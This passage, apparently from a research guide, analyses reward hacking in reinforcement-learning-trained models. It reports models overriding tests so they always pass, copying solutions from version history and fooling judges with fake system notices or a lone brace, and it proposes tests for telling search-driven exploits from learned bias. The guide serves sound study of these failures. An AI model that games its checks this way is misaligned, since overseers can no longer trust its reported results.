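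The results for actions and observations are weaker evidence of search dependence. Finer control in the traffic setting and more frequent testing for infections in the epidemic setting both lowered the true reward, but neither had a clear effect on the proxy reward. A stronger search for proxy reward should normally find more of it. When only the true reward changes, the agent may have learned a different policy with about the same proxy reward.

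In one of the Riverraid cases, the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying. Pan and colleagues do not count this case among the five failures, but true reward fell when they trained an agent on the proxy for longer. A proxy that shows no failure along one dimension may therefore still fail along another.

The problem is worse with language models, because a larger or longer-trained model also has more knowledge and different dispositions. It may have learned how test suites usually work and where programmers tend to leave answer files, and its training may have made it more or less inclined to use them. Thaman's results suggest that capability alone does not determine how often a model cheats. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved similar shares of the standard tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases and Opus in none.

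Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3, which cheated in 0.6% of cases, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which cheated in 13.9%. This comparison removes part of the confound because the two models differ only in their later training. They also succeeded at similar rates, 77.8% and 81.2% of tasks, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to account for the whole gap in cheating. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. But heavier search during the later training is only one possible cause of R1-Zero's higher rate. Others are different training problems and the lack of supervised examples of good conduct.

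Gao and colleagues found some evidence that a larger model does not always act like a stronger search. They optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold score was nearly the same, although they had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. They tested only these two sizes, and their models were older than those that now cheat on coding tasks.

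Best-of-n from a fixed model avoids the confound. Every output comes from the same parameters, and so from the same knowledge, skills and dispositions. If failures become more common as n grows, only selection can have caused the increase. This holds only if the draws are independent. An agent that remembers its earlier attempts, like those that played ten games in a row, can learn from them, so its later attempts in effect come from a different policy.

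The cleaner test can be expensive. Thaman paid $5 to $50 for each attempt with leading models, so 1,000 draws on one task would cost $5,000 to $50,000. The test also covers only what the reference policy produces in the draws taken. If an exploit appears in none of N independent outputs, its propensity is probably below 3/N, or about 0.02% for a pool of 12,600. Reinforcement learning may still reach such an exploit by building on partial successes, although it can reinforce only what the model produces.

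Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning can save copies of the model during training and run the same best-of-n test on each. Any rise in failures with n within one copy comes from selection, while a rise in single-draw failures from one copy to the next comes from training. If an exploit appears only at 1,000 draws in the first copy but at a single draw in the last, the original model already produced it, and training made it common.

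## How to read what replaces a blocked exploit

Developers who find an exploit usually patch it by changing the evaluator, the environment or the system so that the exploit no longer works. A similar exploit often takes its place. Weak searches and ordinary learners can produce such replacements, as can a powerful search for loopholes. To tell these cases apart, engineers need to know how much search is needed to find the replacement and how close it is to the boundary of what the patch blocks.

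### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that penalties for specific bad behaviors tend to fail in a predictable way. If programmers penalize the option an AI ranks highest, the AI may switch to the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover.

The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make humans happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts to consider drugs, and the programmers respond with one patch after another.

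| The AI plans to | The programmers penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the prohibited list |
| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Machines forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to give people heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
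| Run advertisements for heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

The AI then goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well until it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit. At that point it finds that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

Cocaine, the new drug and the altered brains come up only after the AI becomes more capable and can consider more options. But the separate machine, the paid humans and the advertisements each follow directly from the previous patch, with no gain in capability. So even in this story, half of the replacements need no wider search than the AI was already doing.

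The argument has three preconditions:

- The AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that can land on a similar option meeting the same criterion.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighboring options. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a programmer can check every square and confirm that none works just like the center.
- The programmers have no complete specification of what they value. A chess program has an exact test for a won game, so nobody needs to keep patching its idea of winning.

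Coding environments easily meet the second precondition. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents with reinforcement learning, describes models that, instead of writing their own solutions, copied existing ones from the project's version history, build folders, spare copies of the source code, package archives and software caches. In one environment during an early run, models did this in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of rewarded attempts. Blocking only the version history would have left several similar routes open.

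The Arbital article concludes that an AI should work within a set of approved strategies instead of avoiding a growing list of banned ones. In a comment on it, alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximizing something minus a list of ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so he doubts that sensible developers would build such a system. Yudkowsky replies that they may really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options.

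### Learning what the patches are for

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and after another patch, a red one. To prevent this, Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the patches as examples and learn what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases.

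He hopes that a varied enough list would generalize much further. For example, a system given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether this can work, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the human who writes the patches.

Whether the proposal works depends on the learner's inductive bias. One commenter argues that neural networks' bias toward simplicity should help, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colors. Another replies that the unwanted rule is sometimes simpler. If humans reward a system by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may explain the data more simply than any account of what the humans want. A system that learns from patches can therefore fail by learning another shortcut. Armstrong later commented that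 he no longer really agreed with the post.

### Reward bias substitution

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study what happens when developers patch a learned reward model. These models often favor features that don't improve an answer, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Developers commonly correct one of these biases at a time. Reward bias substitution occurs when the correction shifts optimization onto another unwanted feature without improving the true reward.

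In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning against an existing reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

patched reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They trained four models for 600 steps at each of three penalty strengths. The table gives the averages and the results for the model before this training.

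| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open-ended questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But the models became less accurate on open-ended factual questions and more confident in their answers. Their confidence also became less predictive of which answers were correct. All these changes were statistically significant at λ = 8, while those at λ = 4 were at or near the borderline. Sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer when the user pushed back, did not change significantly.

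Training without the length penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. The mechanism is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models already score confident answers higher, but they did not test whether the trained models relied more on confidence to earn reward. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew by 19 percentage points, but only 4 of those came from higher confidence and the other 15 came from lower accuracy. The experiment covers one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

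### Removed, moved or overcorrected

Lamparth and colleagues classify a patch by comparing a system optimized for the original reward with one optimized for the patched reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
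| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty counts as harmful substitution. Another category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate them, for example on whether humans or language models labeled it.

Developers usually check a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward.

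In their proof, each response has three numbers: a for the targeted feature, b for another unwanted feature, and v for true value. The original reward is a + b + v, and the patch reduces it to b + v. The three numbers are independent in the audit set, but a can be correlated with b or v in the starting model's outputs. Each number is normally distributed with variance 1, and b and v are uncorrelated.

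Optimizing for a also raises whatever goes along with it in the starting model's outputs, and the patch removes this side effect. If training includes a KL penalty of strength β, the patch changes the averages of b and v by

change in b = −r(a,b)/β and change in v = −r(a,v)/β,

where r is the correlation in the starting model's outputs. With β = 1, four starting models give four different outcomes.

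| r(a,b) | r(a,v) | Change in b | Change in v | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same audit set and the same two reward formulas, so their audit scores are the same. They differ only in the starting model. Measuring true value and the other unwanted features in the outputs of both optimized systems is enough to tell the cases apart.

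The definition of substitution covers any change in how common another unwanted feature is, including a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the other feature becomes less common. Engineers should therefore record whether each feature became more or less common before they conclude that the system has found a new exploit.

A patch can also change the search pressure by accident. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change how responses are ranked, so ranking accuracy stays the same. But under a fixed KL penalty, it has the same effect as halving the penalty, which lets the optimized system move farther from the reference policy. A failure that appears after such a patch might be an exploit that the system couldn't reach under the old settings.

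### What published mitigations report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough to show that a bias was gone and had not moved elsewhere. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two came from the survey's own retests. Another twelve reported a higher true reward but did not adequately track other unwanted features. The other thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the true reward. None of the 30 measured the optimized model's confidence, even though a length correction is likely to affect it.

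The retests show how a patch can pass its audit and still fail. One published method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, this cut the size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over five reward models. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics problems, the method lowered one reward model's best-of-64 accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. The second method retested removes a length signal from the reward model's internal activations. It improved results on the general instructions for four of the five reward models.

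### Replacement without strong search

A replacement doesn't show that a strong search produced it. Arbital grants this in an aside about an early, weak chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that move, the program may well start throwing its queen onto the left edge for the same reason, because the patch blocked one result of the flaw without fixing the flaw.

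The single-pass sorting program from earlier can fail the same way. Suppose the developers add training lists in which some groups of three neighbors are in reverse order, such as 3, 2, 1. One pass no longer sorts every training list, but two passes do. A retrained model may therefore learn to write two-pass programs, which still fail on some other lists, turning 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, 4. The new shortcut fails on lists only slightly harder than the ones the developers added, but the model didn't need a large search to learn it.

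In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers using pictures that each showed a car, a background and another object. The classifiers had to tell whether the car was an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background and the extra object each matched the car's type 95% of the time, so either could serve as a shortcut. Existing methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

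Simple addition can explain such a swap. Suppose the car provides 2 points of evidence for the right answer, and the background and the object each provide 3 points for whichever answer they suggest. If only the object is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, and the classifier is right. If a patch removes the background's influence, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. The object has the same weight as before, but the background no longer cancels it out.

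Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to test pictures cut the overall accuracy of a common network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. A version trained on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture, gained 52 points on cartons but lost only 17.3 points overall. The larger gain on cartons suggests that this version relied more on the watermark than the ordinary network did, but the smaller overall loss suggests that it relied less.

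These classifiers learned from labeled pictures and did not search for high-scoring outputs. The length experiment used reinforcement learning, but with the same number of steps at every penalty strength, so it can't show whether the side effects depend on search. Lamparth and colleagues say substitution can arise even under moderate optimization.

### Distance from the patch and search pressure

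If the score keeps rising up to the limit set by a patch, a stronger search will find solutions closer to that limit. Suppose an evaluator prefers longer answers, and developers reject anything over 300 words. If the model's allowed answers are spread evenly between 0 and 300 words, the longest of n answers will be, on average, 300/(n + 1) words short of the limit. That gap is 150 words for one answer, 30 for nine and 3 for 99. A gap that shrinks like this as n grows is evidence that selection still favors what the patch restricts.

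One measurement of distance can't show this. The two-pass program is just beyond its patch at a single draw, and more selection wouldn't change that distance. After reinforcement learning with the 300-word limit, a model may also write 299-word answers every time. Engineers should therefore measure the distance at several levels of search pressure and, as in the search-pressure test, in saved copies of the model.

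Judging distance also requires a measure of similarity, such as the number of edits between two programs. Engineers should choose the measure before they see the replacement, because almost any new failure can seem close to the old one in some respect. Some patches have no edge between what they block and what they allow. The length penalty, for example, lowers the reward slightly for every extra token, so the only useful signs are changes in other features and how those changes depend on search pressure.

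### The patch test

The patch test compares what happens before and after a patch while keeping the rest of the setup fixed.

1. Save a large pool of outputs from the reference policy before patching. Record how often the known exploit appears at one draw and at several values of n, and write down the replacements that seem likely.
2. Patch the exploit and check the patch directly. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) accepts a new test only if the correct solution passes it and the targeted exploit fails it. A language model's opinion that the test blocks the exploit is not enough.
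3. Score the old pool with the patched evaluator and work out what best-of-n would now select. This requires no retraining and shows which replacements the reference policy already produces.
4. Optimize again from the same starting model with the patched evaluator, and repeat the original training as a control. Use the same number of steps and samples, check that the patch has not changed the scale of the rewards, and run several seeds.
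5. Measure the newly optimized system on its own outputs. Record its true score with an independent check, along with any unwanted features that the patch did not target. For language models, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
6. Repeat the optimization at lower and higher search pressure, and record when the replacement appears and how far it lies from the edge of the patch.

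The third step can measure the patch's effect. Suppose the developers in the sorting example reject any output whose class defines its own equality check. One program in 2,000 gets around this by inheriting the check from another class, and only programs of this kind now get a perfect score. Best-of-10 would select one 0.5% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 39% of the time. The pool would need about 6,000 programs for a 95% chance of containing one. The patch has raised the search needed for a perfect exploit from 7.6 bits to 11, which protects a small search but not a very large one.

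If the true score falls in the fifth step, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If one of them raises the true score above its level with no correction, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction may have removed something that carried information about quality. They also recommend testing with at least two unrelated starting models, since the starting model alone can determine the outcome.

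| When the replacement appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| At one draw from the old model, about as often as the blocked exploit | The same habit in another form |
| Only in large batches from the old model, and closer to the edge as n grows | An exploit that depends on search |
| Only after retraining, even with little search pressure | A new shortcut, or a side effect of the patch |
| Only after retraining with high search pressure | An exploit that training found and then made common |

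As in the earlier test for shortcuts, a new shortcut should disappear when developers break the correlation behind it. How to read a replacement also depends on the type of patch. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes fixing bugs in a system's environment from changing what the system is rewarded for, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Blocking access to a leaked file leaves the reward for honest work unchanged, but a length penalty changes the reward for every answer, so it can cause side effects even where there was no exploit.

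If no replacement appears, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search for one was. The report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a separate "hack agent" that looked for ways to cheat after the developers had closed the leaks they knew about. It found many routes that had not appeared in training and that the existing cleanup had missed. The developers patched these and ran the agent again, repeating this until it found no successful exploit in any environment. This is better evidence that no exploits remain than a training run in which none appeared, because the agent was deliberately looking for them. But its discoveries don't show that ordinary training would have found the same routes, and its final failure doesn't rule out exploits that a stronger search could find.

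## How to judge cases in which learned bias and search both act

In systems trained by reinforcement learning, many failures come from both learned bias and search. Earlier learning determines which exploits a model tends to produce, and the search then reinforces the ones that the evaluator accepts. Engineers can ask which change would have altered the outcome. It usually makes no sense to ask what percentage of the failure comes from each cause, because removing either one may remove the whole failure.

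### Exposure

The study by Lyu and colleagues, in which a small language model learned to fool judges with answers such as a lone opening brace, measures both causes at once. It defines a pattern's exposure as

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of responses sampled per training step, p is the model's propensity for the pattern, and f is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of rewards that the pattern earns per step, on average, when training starts.

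The training runs sampled 256 responses per step. Suppose pattern A makes up 2% of the responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while pattern B makes up 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. A is then rewarded about 3.1 times per step and B about 1.2 times, so A should take hold first, even though a B response is more likely to fool the judge. B would be ahead if the model produced both equally often, so the order depends on the model's prior tendency to produce each pattern.

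To test the idea, the researchers had to vary propensity without changing the judge. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, but replaced some with examples of 14 known patterns. They made three versions of this data. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4% in the third, so they could test every judge on every pattern at three propensities. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured propensity from 4,000 samples per model and problem set, measured acceptance on 471 problems, and recorded each pattern's exposure.

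Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In five of the runs, it ranked first on neither acceptance rate nor propensity. The step at which exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the pattern's exposure, which would be about step 90 for pattern A.

The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests. Acceptance alone also does well at the coarser task of separating patterns that a model came to exploit from patterns that it did not. For a random pair with one pattern of each kind, drawn from the runs with the four main judges, acceptance ranks the exploited pattern higher 94% of the time and exposure does so 97% of the time. Propensity matters most for distinguishing among the patterns that a judge readily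 accepts.

A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly and another 93.3%, but on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

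### When the two factors disagree

Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, a share that developers would probably notice. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the model produced one pattern more often but the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

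| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | Lone opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| 2 | "Thought process:" and nothing more | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
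| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. In the first two pairs, the order would have reversed if the model had been equally prone to both patterns, so the model's prior tendency decided the outcome. In the third pair, the order would have reversed if the judge had accepted both patterns at the same rate, so the judge's errors decided it. Claiming that a proof exists won in one of these two situations and lost in the other.

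The researchers also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, as a developer might patch a known exploit. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while acceptance alone predicted it in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had previously taken over, another took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

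Exposure was wrong in one run, where it pointed to the fake system notice. The judge accepted that notice 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the model's outputs overall, so producing the notice gave the model almost no advantage.

### Why hard problems favor exploits

An exploit's advantage depends on how often other responses succeed, because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same problem. With eight responses per problem, an accepted response gets an advantage of

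√(7(1 − q)/(8q)),

where q is the share of the eight that the judge accepts. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces a response. It is about 2.5 if only one response was accepted, but 0.54 if six were.

An exploit is often the only accepted response to a hard problem. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that shared a judge and starting model, with one run in each pair on hard problems and the other on easy ones. Exploitation took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

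The judge accepts Pattern A 60% of the time. With the same exposure, the pattern would become more common if the judge accepts 20% of the model's responses, but on average less common if it accepts 65%. Engineers who estimate exposure should therefore also record how often the judge accepts the model's ordinary responses.

### The first exploit is not always the last

Exposure at the start of training predicts which exploit appears first, but not which one the model will use at the end. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern displaced the first by the end of training. In one of these three, the model began to exploit the lone brace at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 170.

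This happens because each response is compared with the others in its group. Early on, most of the others are honest attempts, which usually fail on hard problems, so pattern A has an advantage. Once A makes up nearly all the responses, the average acceptance rate is close to A's 60%, and the advantage disappears. Pattern B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, then beats the average whenever the model produces it. In all six runs where a second pattern took hold, both main and masked, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

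The pattern that the judge accepts more often can replace the first exploit only if it hasn't already vanished from the model's outputs. In one run it had, so the first exploit remained. Prior tendency thus determined how exploitation began, while the judge's errors had more influence on how it ended. An engineer who examines only the final model could easily underrate the role of prior tendency.

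The evidence comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and 14 planted patterns. Planting more examples had an effect in the expected direction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experiments show clearly how the two factors combine in this setting, but they provide less evidence about which exploits would appear in larger models without planting.

### Honest rewards can spread an exploit

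A model can also become more likely to use an exploit before the evaluator's flaw matters much. If the exploit tends to appear in good answers, rewarding those answers makes it more common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to a language-model judge. The judge scored each answer normally, then added a bonus if the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The researchers also kept the score without the bonus to see when the two scores diverged.

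For each feature, they used the first 60 training steps, before any hacking, to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Feature rewarded by the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
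| A particular output format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

These results come from instruction-following tasks, and three runs on health questions showed the same order. Hacking never appeared in two other runs, perhaps because the model rarely produced the rewarded features on those tasks. Six onsets are too few to establish a general rule, but they fit the idea that ordinary learning can strengthen an exploit as a side effect until the search favors it directly.

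How easily a model can produce an exploit also matters after hacking begins. When Wang, Hao and colleagues directly asked the model for each feature, it produced the format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format was also the only exploit that did not spread rapidly once hacking began.

### Fine-tuning can change the form of an exploit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a prior tendency to cheat that nobody deliberately planted. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It can edit both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that contains the test for its solution, so it can cheat by changing the puzzle or by making the test always pass.

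The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini as fine-tuning data and kept those that passed the test, which served as the proxy. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes tampered with the files when it could not solve a puzzle.

The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, show how the two causes interact:

- Reinforcement learning alone did not teach it to cheat.
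- Fine-tuning on the contaminated data alone left its cheating rate near zero.
- Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised the rate to 96%.
- Cheating stayed near zero when the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

Neither cause had much effect without the other. An engineer who ran only the data test would conclude that the contaminated examples caused the failure, and one who only compared the model before and after reinforcement learning would attribute it to the search. Both would be right, but each would have found only one way to prevent the failure.

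More contamination generally made cheating start earlier. The researchers varied the share of cheats from 5% to 20% for three smaller models, keeping the dataset at 2,000 examples. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every share, so contamination mainly affected when cheating began. In the other two models, the cheating rate leveled off lower at 5% than at higher shares. Susceptibility also differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after the original contaminated fine-tuning.

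Fine-tuning also seems to have determined how the models cheated. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it nearly always overrode the test, which was one of o4-mini's methods. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always cheated by changing the target number to one it could reach. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the difference.

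However, the models learned more than one trick. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the 7B model cheated by copying expected values from the visible tests. Among its solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterward.

### A shortcut in the reward model, amplified by the policy

In other cases, learned bias and search act in different systems. A reward model first learns a shortcut from human preferences, and the policy trained against it then finds outputs that exploit the shortcut. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat this kind of reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning. That describes the reward model well, but the policy's behavior also depends on how hard the policy optimizes.

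Answer length is the best-studied example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets, covering general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). They then used reinforcement learning to train policies against these reward models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
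| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers estimated the last row by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. In the WebGPT data, a slight preference for longer answers became a strong correlation in the reward model, and the policy then more than doubled the length of its answers. WebGPT had the smallest skew in its preferences but the largest share of reward gain from length. The amount of bias in the data therefore says little about how much of the final behavior it will explain. (The Stack answers were already near the length limit, so they had less room to grow.)

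Changing either stage reduced the problem. On WebGPT, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy cut the final length from 230 tokens to 120, still above the original 100. On Stack, training the reward model on preferences balanced by length nearly eliminated its correlation with length. The policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. But balancing barely changed the correlation on RLCD, and on WebGPT it left a reward model that was hardly better than chance. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward models were the main source of the bias.

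Such a bias can reverse over time. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on mathematics answers and found that an older one favored wordy answers, while several leading ones penalized them. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A policy trained against a model that penalizes length might sacrifice accuracy to be brief. The patch studies by Lamparth and colleagues raise a related concern, that removing one bias can shift optimization to another.

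### How much a search amplifies a learned bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the amplification mathematically for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper analyzes an ideal form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

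In the simplest case, all agreeing responses get the same reward, which exceeds the reward for every correcting response by Δ. The probability of agreement then changes from p to p′ according to

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + βΔ.

The first term on the right is the policy's prior tendency, and the second is the reward model's bias multiplied by the strength of the search. If βΔ = 2, a policy that agreed 10% of the time will agree 45% of the time, but one that agreed 0.1% of the time will agree only 0.7% of the time. The formula separates the prior tendency from the amplification, but it can't divide the amplification between bias and search, because the two are multiplied and doubling β has the same effect as doubling Δ.

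Real rewards vary within each group. The gap between the groups' average rewards predicts which group a weak search will favor, but a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can determine the result of a strong search. A bias that appears harmless on average may therefore produce an exploit that depends on search.

To test the predicted direction, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they then applied best-of-n sampling to a separate policy, agreement rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others. So the same search increased or reduced sycophancy depending on what the reward model had learned.

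Developers can check a reward model for shortcuts before they train any policy against it. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the formatting, wordiness or tone of a preferred answer but keeps its content, then checks whether the reward model still ranks it above the rejected answer. A reversal shows that the ranking depended on surface features. The method uses these results to score training examples and gives less weight to suspect ones. The final reward model was worse than one trained ordinarily when the scores were computed once before training, but better when they were updated throughout. A check on an unfinished reward model may therefore miss the shortcuts that the finished one uses.

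### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Finding them requires search, but the search can take little computation. In a common attack on small color images, the attacker changes each color value by at most 3% of its range. The attack takes ten steps, each in the direction that most increases the score of a chosen wrong class. So few steps can be enough because the classifier's score guides each one.

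Search finds these attacks, but they often work on other classifiers too, even ones trained independently. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to a shared learned bias. Images contain faint patterns that predict the right class, but people cannot see them and small changes can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any predictive pattern, so different classifiers learn similar ones, and an attack that reverses such a pattern can fool them all.

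"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers altered images so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong class, then labeled them with that class. To a person, the dataset looked entirely mislabeled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. Yet a new classifier trained only on this dataset did well on ordinary, correctly labeled images, so the alterations must have contained information useful for classification.

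Two replies narrowed this conclusion. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that faint traces of ordinary, visible features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) changed the search to look for alterations that fooled one classifier but left ten others correct.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
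| Fools the targeted classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |

New classifiers trained on Nakkiran's altered images did not learn to recognize the original classes. The same classifier therefore has both weaknesses that others share and weaknesses of its own, and the search method affects which kind an attacker finds. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful features explained every adversarial example, and that the result strengthened the link between such features and transfer.

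Models can also share weaknesses that don't come from useful patterns in the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) traces some attacks to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap and interfere. In artificial settings, the share of attacks that transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became more similar.

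Developers can test whether an exploit of a learned evaluator transfers to similar evaluators. They can train several reward models on the same data from different random starts, search for an exploit against one of them, and score that exploit with the others. If most of the others also score it highly, the exploit probably relies on a bias that such reward models tend to learn, and the developers should change the data. If only the original model scores it highly, averaging several reward models may be enough to block it. The search was necessary to find the exploit in both cases.

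### A rule for reporting mixed cases

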